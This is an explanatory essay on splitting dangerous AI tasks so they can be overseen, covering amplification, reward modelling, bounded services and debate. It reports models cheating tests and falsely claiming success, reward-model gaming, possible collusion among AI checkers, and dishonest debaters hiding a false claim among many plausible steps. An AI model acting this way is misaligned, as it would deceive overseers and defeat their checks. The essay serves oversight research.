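# Splitting dangerous AI tasks into parts that can be safely overseen

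## What it means to split a dangerous task

Task decomposition means breaking a large piece of work into smaller pieces so that different workers can do them or different people can check them. Software firms and accounting departments depend on it. In AI safety, the idea is used more narrowly, for work that people would like to hand to AI systems but that could cause serious harm if an AI did it wrongly and is too long or intricate for a person to check in full. Since 2018, several research programmes have rested on the hope that people can gain good grounds for trusting the whole by splitting such work into manageable pieces and overseeing those.

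The most serious problems come from tasks that are both dangerous and hard to check. If a task is dangerous but easy to check, a reviewer can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. If a task is hard to check but harmless, people can use the result and see whether it works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a task that is both dangerous and hard to check: deciding whether a new and very capable AI system is safe to release. Releasing the system to find out could do great damage, so people have to rely on indirect evidence. The paper calls weighing this evidence a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria of success, on which experts may disagree. In physics, later experiments usually expose an earlier error of judgement, but here the error might come to light only after the release.

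Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Decomposition is one family of these methods. Usage of the term varies: *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for AI systems beyond human intelligence, while an OpenAI researcher's talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, applies it to the everyday problem of human code review keeping up with AI. The need for such methods is growing because each new generation of models gives human evaluators longer and more complex outputs to assess (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*).

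### Four stages

A decomposer, either a person or a model, chooses how to split the task. Workers, usually AI systems, complete the parts. An overseer, either a person or a trusted model, judges what they produce. Recomposition then combines their results into a result for the whole task. Any of these four stages can fail even if the other three succeed.

The choice of split affects which dangers get noticed. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei give an example in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced a method of training AI through repeated splitting. The task is to defend a network of servers and routers, which is too big a job for one person to judge. They divide it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Without the third part, workers could do the other two perfectly and still leave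 the network open to an attack that uses both servers and routers. Whoever splits the task therefore has to suspect an interaction before anyone has studied it.

People can fix the split in advance or let a model help choose it. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to get better answers from language models, notes that a split designed by people suits work with a known procedure, such as designing, coding, reviewing and testing software. Such a split gives more predictable results but cannot adapt to an unusual case. A model can adapt the split, but it may leave out the question that matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-5-mini break questions into about nine subtasks each and pass people the ones on which it reported low confidence. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long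 texts but did not rise on three sets of questions about deception. Those questions were about whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model split up the topic of the conversation instead, producing subtasks about gardening advice, for example. Because no subtask covered deception, even careful work on the subtasks could not have answered the original question. The test covered only 122 questions across eight datasets, so the size of any single gain is uncertain, but the way the split failed is clear.

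Doing the parts separately also creates problems, the most obvious of which is missing context. OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, until it had covered the whole book. According to *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from a 2023 course on AI safety, most of the results were good, but the method can miss the high-level plot. This is to be expected, since a worker who sees only one page cannot know which of its details will matter two hundred pages later.

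A worker may also do its part badly but make it look good. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives his impression that AI systems are improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good, especially where checking is hard. Developers' own evaluations from spring 2026, which Bowkis and colleagues collect, are consistent with this. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

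Judging the parts should catch this if the overseer actually judges them. Shi and colleagues tested a method in which a model splits a question into subtasks, drafts answers to those where its confidence is high, and leaves the rest to a human rater. With this help, the overall accuracy of three-rater committees rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the questions the model alone got wrong, where an overseer is most needed, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly read over its answers. The study compares groups of ratings and does not establish that the assistance caused the drop, but it does show that overall accuracy can rise while raters correct fewer of the model's mistakes.

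Recomposition can cause harm even when every subtask is harmless and works. Mai and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. It has three subtasks: ask a person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that suits everybody, and reserve a table. If the agent asks everyone, finds a restaurant they all like, and then books it, the group gets its dinner. If it does the same subtasks in a different order, booking a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits everybody, the group still gets its dinner, but the other restaurants hold tables that nobody will use.

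Mai and colleagues warn against making the parts even smaller, because the simpler the subtasks become, the more of the difficult logic moves into the step that joins them. If a decomposer cuts a task into trivial pieces, all of the task's difficulty may end up in the recomposition, leaving the overseer with nothing hard to judge.

### Two meanings of "small enough"

Writers who recommend small parts use "small" in two senses. Some mean that each part falls under a hazard threshold, the most harm, or chance of harm, that a single subtask may carry. Others mean that each part falls under a judgement threshold, the hardest subtask that the overseer can still judge reliably. OpenAI's proposal uses the second sense, since it assumes that people can handle very small instances of a task, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Bowkis and colleagues require less. They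 expect some subtasks to remain matters of judgement on which experts differ, and consider a split useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole task. They leave open how far this holds for AI safety research.

A part can meet one threshold and fail the other. Suppose a couple ask an AI agent to organise their wedding. One part of the job is to translate a Hungarian poem for the printed programme. A clumsy line would do little harm, so the part is far below any sensible hazard threshold. But it fails the judgement threshold, because neither of them reads Hungarian and they can't tell a good translation from a bad one. Another part is to send the venue a deposit of £15,000. This meets the judgement threshold, because anyone can check the account number against the contract in ten seconds, but it can fail the hazard threshold, because a wrong digit could cost the couple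 the whole sum.

The remedies differ too. People who cannot read any line of the poem need a friend who can, and cutting it into single lines does not help them. To protect the deposit, they only need to check the account number, but they must do so before the money leaves. Splitting the payment into fifteen transfers of £1,000 would lower the hazard of each transfer, but they would still lose £15,000 if all fifteen went to the same wrong account.

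Keeping the risk of each part low does not always keep the total risk low. If a job has 200 parts, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of causing some harm, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Whoever sets a hazard threshold for the parts has to know how many there will be and whether their harms add up.

### Separation of duties

Businesses have long split tasks this way to prevent theft. One employee orders goods, another approves the order and a third pays the supplier. Accountants call this separation of duties. It works mainly by reducing the hazard of each job, since an employee who wants to send company money to a fake firm can't complete the fraud alone. It also gives the approver an order small enough to judge.

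The principle entered computer security in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as "separation of privilege," one of eight design principles. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different people or programs can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons launches. A companion principle, least privilege, gives every program only the powers its job requires. This limits the damage from an error and is close to a hazard threshold for software.

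David Clark and David Wilson brought the accounting rule itself into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They divide a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice and authorising payment. Payment should go ahead only if the other three steps were done properly. When different people perform the steps, the books should match what is in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson accept that collusion defeats the scheme, and suggest picking the people for a transaction at random so that would-be conspirators cannot count on working together.

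A common objection to using several powerful AI systems to check one another is that they would collude against the people in charge. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has argued for building AI as a collection of bounded services, thinks there are ways to prevent this, according to *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*.

But AI systems can defeat a separation of duties without any conspiracy. Three employees have different histories and different things to lose, whereas three copies of one model have the same training, so a case that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. *Schneider on Security* describes the same weakness in replicated computers. Machines in separate places tend to break down independently, but an attack that succeeds against one replica would probably succeed against the rest. Errors that share a cause are called correlated errors, and even models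 from different companies make them. Shi and colleagues measured how far pairs of judges went wrong on the same questions, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means complete overlap. Two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, scored 0.60 with each other, compared with 0.41 for humans paired with a model. An approver that makes the same mistakes as the buyer adds much less protection than an independent one would.

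### When good parts make a good whole

A decomposition is sound when, under stated assumptions, acceptable parts guarantee an acceptable whole. "Acceptable" can refer to either threshold, so a split can be sound for correctness but not for harm. The guarantee depends on the parts covering the whole task, including the interactions between them, on recomposition following the plan, and on the overseer's mistakes being rare and independent enough not to accumulate. The restaurant booking breaks the assumption about recomposition, and the gardening subtasks break the one about coverage.

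Mai and colleagues rely on a more modest hypothesis, which they call part-to-complete generalisation. If a model's solutions to subtasks agree with human values, the hypothesis goes, the whole it builds from them will too. This describes a tendency of trained models, not a guarantee, and they say that its extent must be measured for different tasks and models.

Theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions, and sometimes that no guarantee is possible. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, when it requires something from each. Checking components one at a time therefore cannot guarantee that every system is safe. The proof does not show how often real systems are built that way, and a theoretical guarantee applies only where its assumptions hold.

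Controlled experiments can test whether people and models behave as the assumptions require. In the usual design, known as sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, so that the experts can then grade the supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early trial in which people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on two sets of test questions than either they or the assistant did alone. Because such experiments need an answer key and must be harmless, they can provide a good deal of evidence about the judgement threshold on ordinary questions, but much less about tasks that no expert can grade or situations where the stakes are high.

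Observing working systems shows what laboratory tests leave out. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines add-ons for AI agents, where one add-on may only read files and another may only use the network. Each complies with a rule against combining file and network access, but an agent with both installed breaks it. The study examines how common such combinations are in real collections of add-ons, and when an agent actually tries to use one. For faults that emerge only as agents interact over time, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running the whole system in a closed environment for many rounds, which is harder than testing each agent separately.

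Records of ordinary use can also miss faults. The talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* reports that a model reviews every internal code change at OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. It also warns that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much. Positive reactions do not measure how many faults the model missed, and if developers stop looking for faults themselves, fewer of the missed ones will be recorded.

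## Proposals for training and building AI out of supervised parts

People who cannot check a task also have trouble training an AI to do it. Training needs a signal, a measure of how good each attempt was. Developers usually get this signal from an automatic score, as in chess, or from people who demonstrate the task or rate attempts at it. Neither works well for a job like designing a city's transit system. No formula scores the design, a single person can't evaluate all of it, and the city might not find out how good it was for ten years. Two of the best-known proposals for splitting such work began as ways to build a training signal for a large task out of signals for small ones.

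### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe in detail the method that OpenAI announced with the example of defending a network. A human expert, H, works with an AI model, X, that answers questions. H may consult several copies of X, and X learns to give on its own the answers that H and the copies reach together. Four processes run at the same time:

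1. H takes a question, asks X a subquestion, reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions answers the original question. The system stores a transcript.
2. A second model learns from the transcripts to predict what H does, both which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. This stand-in for H works through many more questions with X's help, which produces a large set of questions and answers.
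4. X trains on that set.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can handle. X learns the answers to the harder questions too, and the process repeats with questions that are harder still. At every stage H with several copies of X does a little better than one copy alone, and X learns from that difference.

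To compare two transit designs, H might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. H can split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and split the question about construction into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. H then has to combine the answers, which takes value judgements, such as which risks the city should accept. Nobody writes these values down, so X has to learn them from how H combines the answers. The way H combines them therefore defines the goal as well as the result.

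Christiano and colleagues say the method rests on one key assumption, that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than a single copy. The improvement can be very small. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn, and the copies can work one after another. This assumption concerns ability, but for the result to be safe, H's choices must also keep the growing system directed at what H wants, and X must learn to give H's answers without acquiring aims of its own. The paper treats the copies as free of conflicting preferences because training prepares each one only to solve the problem it receives. Critics have questioned whether training really has that effect.

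The large question is split into parts only during training. The finished model answers it directly, by a method that may be very different from H's. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it also makes oversight harder, because people who use the finished model have no subanswers to inspect.

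To test whether the loop works at all, they tried it on five puzzles with known answers, using a short program in place of H. In one puzzle, X receives a rule for rearranging 64 items and must work out where a given item ends up after, say, 40 rearrangements. The program splits this into two sets of 20 and keeps splitting until it reaches a single rearrangement, which it can look up. Another puzzle asks for the shortest path through a network. X learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The loop called the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas the ordinary training used tens of millions of worked examples.

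The researchers also tracked accuracy by depth on the rearrangement puzzle. The program working with X was slightly less accurate at each depth than X alone was one level shallower, because a deep answer is right only if several shallower ones are. Some error therefore carries over to deeper questions even when every question is split perfectly. The researchers state plainly that the experiment could not show whether people can split interesting real tasks. OpenAI explained at the time that using people would introduce complications and that it had left this for later. The puzzles could not test safety either, because a wrong answer about a shortest path does no harm.

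### Humans consulting humans

*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post Christiano first published in 2016, describes an ideal version of the process. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. The imagined Hugh inside it can therefore consult another Hugh, who can consult another, without end. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The consultations form a tree. If each Hugh asks three subquestions and the tree stops ten levels below the first Hugh, 88,573 Hughs take part in answering one question.

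Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to say precisely what a person's judgement would be with enough time and help. He did not know whether a realistic version would be as capable as the AI that imitated Hugh, or whether it would keep reflecting Hugh's judgement. A more cautious Hugh makes the system less capable but more likely to serve his interests. A commenter on the post pointed out that the definition is also circular, and that several different machines might satisfy it, some of them strange. For example, if Hugh believes whatever the machine tells him, he will repeat even a wrong answer, and the machine will have correctly predicted what he would say.

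Real models can only approximate HCH. The most direct attempt, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, is to repeatedly train a model to imitate a human who has access to that same model. In the version the paper considers, the human also inspects the model, with the model's help, whenever it changes. This lets the overseer judge more than the model's answers, and much of the later dispute about amplification concerns whether such an inspection could work.

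### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes splitting up the evaluation of an AI agent's work without splitting up the work itself. In ordinary reward modelling, a user rates the agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent is trained to earn high predicted ratings. The user only has to recognise a good result, but this method fails when the result is too hard or too slow to judge, such as a long stretch of machine code or a novel that takes two weeks to read.

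The user first trains an agent to help with judging. That agent helps the user rate a second one on a harder task, the second helps the user rate a third, and so on. In the paper's example, the user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user reads their reports and rates the book. Each assistant's job is easier than the novelist's, and most educated people could do it, so the user can train the assistants by ordinary reward modelling.

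The proposal assumes that models can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support the second assumption with an analogy from computer science, borrowed from work on debate, a related proposal in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take known methods an amount of time that grows exponentially with the network's size, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. The analogy is suggestive, but there is a definite test for a round trip, and nobody has such a test for a novel or for the safety of an AI system.

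They also admit an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be no easier than finding it. They propose asking for an explanation too and judging that. Whether to release a new AI system is a yes-or-no question, so here the method would depend on overseers being able to tell a sound explanation from a persuasive false one.

The split must also cover the whole evaluation. If no assistant checks the dialogue, the novelist can write bad dialogue that raises its score elsewhere. A human author might still write decent dialogue, but training pushes an agent towards whatever scores well. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example in which an agent learned Atari games from a fixed reward model, and its predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. They call such gaming possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. They suggest that users keep rating during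 training, and that one agent propose a split of the evaluation while another looks for omissions.

Ratings normally come after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action was dangerous. One of the paper's suggestions is to split the agent into two parts, one that writes a readable plan and one that carries it out once the user approves it. This helps with the hazard threshold, provided the user can judge the plan.

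The case for the whole chain resembles a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps the user train an aligned successor, then all the agents are aligned. But no agent will be perfectly aligned, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors grow from one agent to the next. Suppose each round multiplies the existing error by a fixed factor and then adds one unit of new error. If the factor is one half, the total never reaches two units. After 20 rounds, the total is 20 units if the factor is one and over a million if it is two. Leike and colleagues hope that groups of agents checking for mistakes could keep errors from growing much, but they offer the proposal as a research direction, not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

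*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment depends on feedback good enough to make the reward model accurate in the situations the agent meets, while inner alignment depends on whether people can inspect the agent and the reward model well enough to prevent deception or disaster. Splitting the evaluation helps mostly with outer alignment.

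### Bounded services

Both training methods are aimed at the judgement threshold. Drexler's proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is closer to a hazard threshold because it limits each component's purpose and resources. He expects broad ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. A translation service, for example, turns one text into another and then stops. It may need to know a lot of history and chemistry, but its task doesn't require planning for the future. The collection includes services that develop new services, so in Drexler's view it could eventually do anything a single, general, self-improving agent could.

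His example is engineering design. One component discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into specifications, and others generate candidate designs and test them in simulation. Only designs that pass screening are built. No component is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

Drexler gives two main reasons to expect components to stay within their limits. Developers decide what information each one receives, and a component can't pass on information it doesn't have. Developers can also penalise wasted computation, so that training removes abilities the task doesn't need. This second argument has become much less convincing. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but companies now build many services on one broadly trained language model, which can translate a menu and plan a bus route. When such a model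 provides a service, developers have to limit it mostly by controlling what it is allowed to see and do.

The system's safety depends on the services not combining into something with open-ended aims. Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that linked services might begin to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build. People could also use the services to build a dangerous agent on purpose.

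Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, raised a different objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). It is hard to ensure that each service is safe if the services are powerful, and hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent if they are weak. Setting a hazard threshold involves the same tradeoff, because a lower threshold makes each part safer but may make the whole less useful than a rival product with no threshold.

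Drexler replies that customers pay for results, such as a drive across town or a spacecraft design, and have little reason to care whether an agent produced them. A company that could build a self-improving agent could more easily use the same technology to automate AI research and development, and so provide a full range of AI services from parts it can test and replace. He accepts that people will hand some decisions to AI because they need speed, such as in financial trading. For slower, strategic decisions, he argues that an AI that can decide well can also offer people good options to choose from.

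This argument is fairly convincing for a customer who wants a bounded product, but much less so for someone who wants to make as much money as possible with minimal supervision. Drexler himself says that agents built to maximise money pose particularly difficult problems. He also suggests that a decision maker short of time could scan the options and make a gut choice. That would keep a person in charge, but if the plans are too complex to evaluate, the person would be choosing without judging them.

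A newer idea also builds AI systems from components, but doesn't predict that AI services will prevail. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses "open agency" to mean building more transparent agents from machine-learning components that are themselves still opaque. Developers can still build agents under this approach, as long as people can follow what passes between the components.

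### A planner that learns to split tasks

Amplification depends on a person to split the task into parts, and Mai and colleagues doubt that people can do this for very complex tasks. They also object that recursive reward modelling removes humans after the first round. This overstates the problem, because Leike and colleagues have the user give feedback at every level, while leaving more and more of the detail to assistants. But the worry behind the objection is reasonable. Human values change, and Mai and colleagues want people to be able to correct the system long after it has become more capable than humans.

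Their design has a planner, which may be far more capable than any person, and a human-level AI that developers have already aligned with people. Training alternates between them. First, people bring the human-level AI up to date with their values by training it on tasks that they can judge themselves. Then the planner practises on hard tasks. It splits each one into subtasks, the human-level AI solves every subtask and marks the solution, and the planner joins the solutions together. A verifier, which applies fixed rules, checks whether the finished result is correct. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the planner to earn more of this reward:

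reward = correctness of the whole + sum of the marks for the parts

The formula doesn't measure whether the whole agrees with human values. In the restaurant booking, suppose the verifier checks only that the group has a table somewhere everyone likes. A planner that books a table at every restaurant anyone mentioned would pass, just like one that books a single table. The subtasks of asking, comparing and booking can earn full marks in both cases, so training doesn't favour the planner that books only one. Mai and colleagues rely here on part-to-complete generalisation, hoping that the planner will learn the intention behind the marks for the parts and follow it when joining them. They compare this to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's judgements seems to learn what those judgements were meant to convey.

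The reward has other weaknesses. The human-level AI marks its own work, so the same misunderstanding may spoil both a solution and its mark (a case of correlated errors). Because the formula adds up the marks, ten easy subtasks can earn more than three demanding ones, so a planner could learn to split tasks more finely than is useful.

They suggest three ways to improve the generalisation. The first is to restrict how the planner may combine parts. The wasteful booking program uses a nested loop to go through each guest and book every restaurant that guest likes. Forbidding nested loops would have ruled it out. But a planner could waste just as many tables with two loops in a row, one that lists every restaurant anyone likes and another that books everything on the list. A restriction stops the bad combinations its designer thought of, and perhaps some others.

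Another suggestion, which follows from their warning against very small parts, is that the planner should keep subtasks at roughly the level a human can understand. The third is that the planner should summarise its complete solution in plain terms for the human-level AI to judge. Only this suggestion has an overseer judge the solution as a whole, and how well it works depends on what the summary includes. For example, "the group has a table at a restaurant they all like" would also be true of the wasteful program, but it leaves out all the other bookings.

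Mai and colleagues argue that harmful behaviour would be harder to develop unnoticed if the planner had to build everything from parts that a human-level AI had checked. Their restaurant example shows how harmful behaviour can still arise from checked parts. They acknowledge that the design does not address inner alignment. They propose measuring how far the generalisation holds through sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts give feedback only on partial solutions to expert tasks that carry some risk.

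The project's web page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists the paper and a talk but no such measurement or other experimental results. It gives somewhat more concrete aims for the planner, which should write subtasks in a fixed format, keep each one simple enough for a weaker language model, and make the final answer as correct as possible.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's replies

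In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long critique of amplification, and Christiano answered it point by point. They agreed that aligned parts do not automatically make an aligned whole. Yudkowsky looked for a further assumption that would make the whole aligned, but found none that he believed.

Yudkowsky drew on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese gives sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. He imagined a crowd of good people carrying out a long computation by hand, each changing a few symbols. Their goodness can't affect the result, because none of them knows what the computation is for. He feared that amplification would create a similar bureaucracy, in which helpers each work for a day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole.

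He asked how helpers who could learn algebra in a day, but not calculus, would invent an advanced method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. They might never do so. If they did, he thought, it would be by running a program they did not understand, and their good intentions would not control what it did.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong goal. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such optimisation, and repeat. He conceded that interactions between well-meaning agents could still produce harmful optimisation, in which case the method would have failed. He thought the real disagreement was over how far people can decompose intellectual work, and proposed settling it by finding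 simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. The research organisation Ought later ran experiments with people on this kind of question.

Yudkowsky saw real promise in the idea that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. But he argued that an imitation that is only good enough to fool an examiner may contain anything the examiner can't detect. He compared it to asking for a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can run the program to confirm that it solves them, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as sending out mobile phone signals. He added that an AI able to imitate people so closely would already be powerful enough to be dangerous, so developers would need a safe, powerful AI before they could use the method to make one.

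Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. The imitations might make plenty of mistakes, but he thought a copy could be less clever without being misaligned. He hoped to use amplification to create an overseer smarter than the model it oversaw, and to let this overseer see the model's internal reasoning. He also wanted techniques for finding the situations in which a model would behave worst. He called both of these hard problems, and said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

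Given these replies, amplification depends on the 2018 paper's key assumption that people can split the work, and also on people being able to detect harmful optimisation inside the models that do it. Being able to split transit plans and shortest-path problems is not evidence that people can detect such optimisation.

### What a design argument can establish

Amplification is the only one of these proposals that came with its own experiment. The rest of the case for them is argument, which can at least show that a goal is not impossible. Leike and colleagues, for example, give a short proof that if any behaviour would satisfy the user, then some reward function would lead a perfect agent to behave that way, namely the one that rewards only satisfactory behaviour. They note that this leaves open whether a model could learn that function from a realistic amount of feedback, and whether a real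 agent would end up doing what it rewards.

An argument is more decisive when it gives a counterexample, such as the restaurant program. In about a dozen lines, the program proves that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, however capable the models are. No number of successful bookings could prove that good parts always combine well, but experiments can show how often they do on ordinary tasks, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on systems built this way.

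For the most dangerous tasks, even that evidence is indirect. Carlsmith explains that an AI must reject a catastrophic option whenever it really has one, but nobody can safely give it one as a test. Developers can only study cases where the AI cannot do serious harm and try to learn how its behaviour carries over to cases where it could. Even in the safe cases, they need accurate judgements of whether the AI followed its instructions, and Carlsmith considers it a key open question whether scalable oversight can provide those judgements.

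## Proofs about judging a whole by judging its parts

Nobody can judge every part of a task that has a million parts, however small each one is. Debate is a way of choosing which part a person should look at. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a method for training AI. Two AI debaters receive a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. A debater wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

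"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters disagree about where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this single line of objections and replies, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather. If both debaters choose their best moves, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines they left out.

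### Finding one wrong number

Suppose Alice claims that these eight numbers add up to 129:

14, 9, 23, 7, 31, 12, 5, 18

The true total is 119. The judge has time to add numbers two at a time and to look up one number on the list, but not to add all eight. Bob has added them all and disputes the claim.

1. Alice has to give a total for each half of the list. She says 53 and 76, which do add up to 129. Bob knows that the second half comes to 66, so he disputes the 76.
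2. Alice splits 76 into 43 and 33. Bob disputes the 33.
3. Alice splits 33 into 5 and 28. Bob disputes the 28.
4. The judge looks at the last number on the list, sees 18, and declares Bob the winner.

The judge did three additions and looked up one number. For a list of a million numbers, the judge would need about twenty additions. Alice can choose where to put the error but can't remove it, because two correct subtotals never add up to a wrong total. If her total had been right, she could have given correct subtotals at every step, and Bob would have lost no matter which half he disputed.

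Bob wins because he has done the whole sum and can recognise the wrong half each time. If he had to guess, and Alice always kept the error in one half, he would find the incorrect number only one time in eight, or about one time in a million on the longer list. Much of the later theory is about debaters who can't tell which half is wrong.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Complexity theorists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory they take grows with their size, n. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than a fixed power, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it resembles 2ⁿ. A judge working alone in polynomial time can answer the problems in a class called P. If someone hands the judge a solution to check, the judge can also settle the problems in NP. Debate goes further, because the judge also hears objections to the solution, replies to the objections, and so on.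 If H is the judge's procedure, q the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ the statements, then Alice can win if

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes.

When the number of statements can grow polynomially, formulas like this cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. One example is playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited. Irving and colleagues conclude that for any PSPACE problem, there is a polynomial-time judge for which a perfectly played debate gives the right answer.

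The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computation, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. For real debaters, their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say experiments are needed to tell whether this is true in a particular setting.

### Obfuscated arguments

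Two years later, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described what happened when people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they needed the debaters' help. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used words ambiguously, and the researchers found rules against both tricks. For example, a debater could clarify an ambiguous word by questioning a member of the opponent's team who had seen only the early part of the debate.

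The researchers found no rule that prevented another trick, called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often split a false argument into many plausible steps so that the fatal error was very hard for anyone to find, even the dishonest debater.

A version in formal logic shows how to build one. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, which as far as anyone knows is as likely to be true as false. Her argument has two steps:

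1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together the steps imply F. Because F is false, exactly one step is wrong. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Bob knows F is false, but unless he can find out whether A is true, he can only say that each step has a 50% chance of being wrong. Alice then defends each step in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is wrong, and Bob has to admit that any particular step is 99.9% likely to be right. A judge who checks ten steps at random has about a 1% chance of finding the error.

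Judges can't rely on such arguments looking suspicious, because honest arguments can look the same. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of the structure was filled in. The biggest disagreement over any of their final claims was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater on these claims, judges often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask. In both kinds of debate, one side presents a long argument, the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is right.

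A reviewer can find every step convincing, be right about nearly all of them, and still accept a false conclusion. Checking a sample of steps supports the conclusion only if a false conclusion would require many wrong steps.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that proves it isn't prime. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X either. Bob, the honest debater, knows that one of these steps is wrong, but he can't say which without making progress towards factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano call the example simplistic and doubt that it would cause problems in a real debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type.

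The example also relies on factoring being hard, which is a less safe assumption than it was in 2020. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies urged a faster move to post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to replace RSA, among other systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot use them to work out how hard factoring still is. If factoring became easy, Bob could answer the argument about RSA-2048, but this would not help him against the version in formal logic, which involves no factoring.

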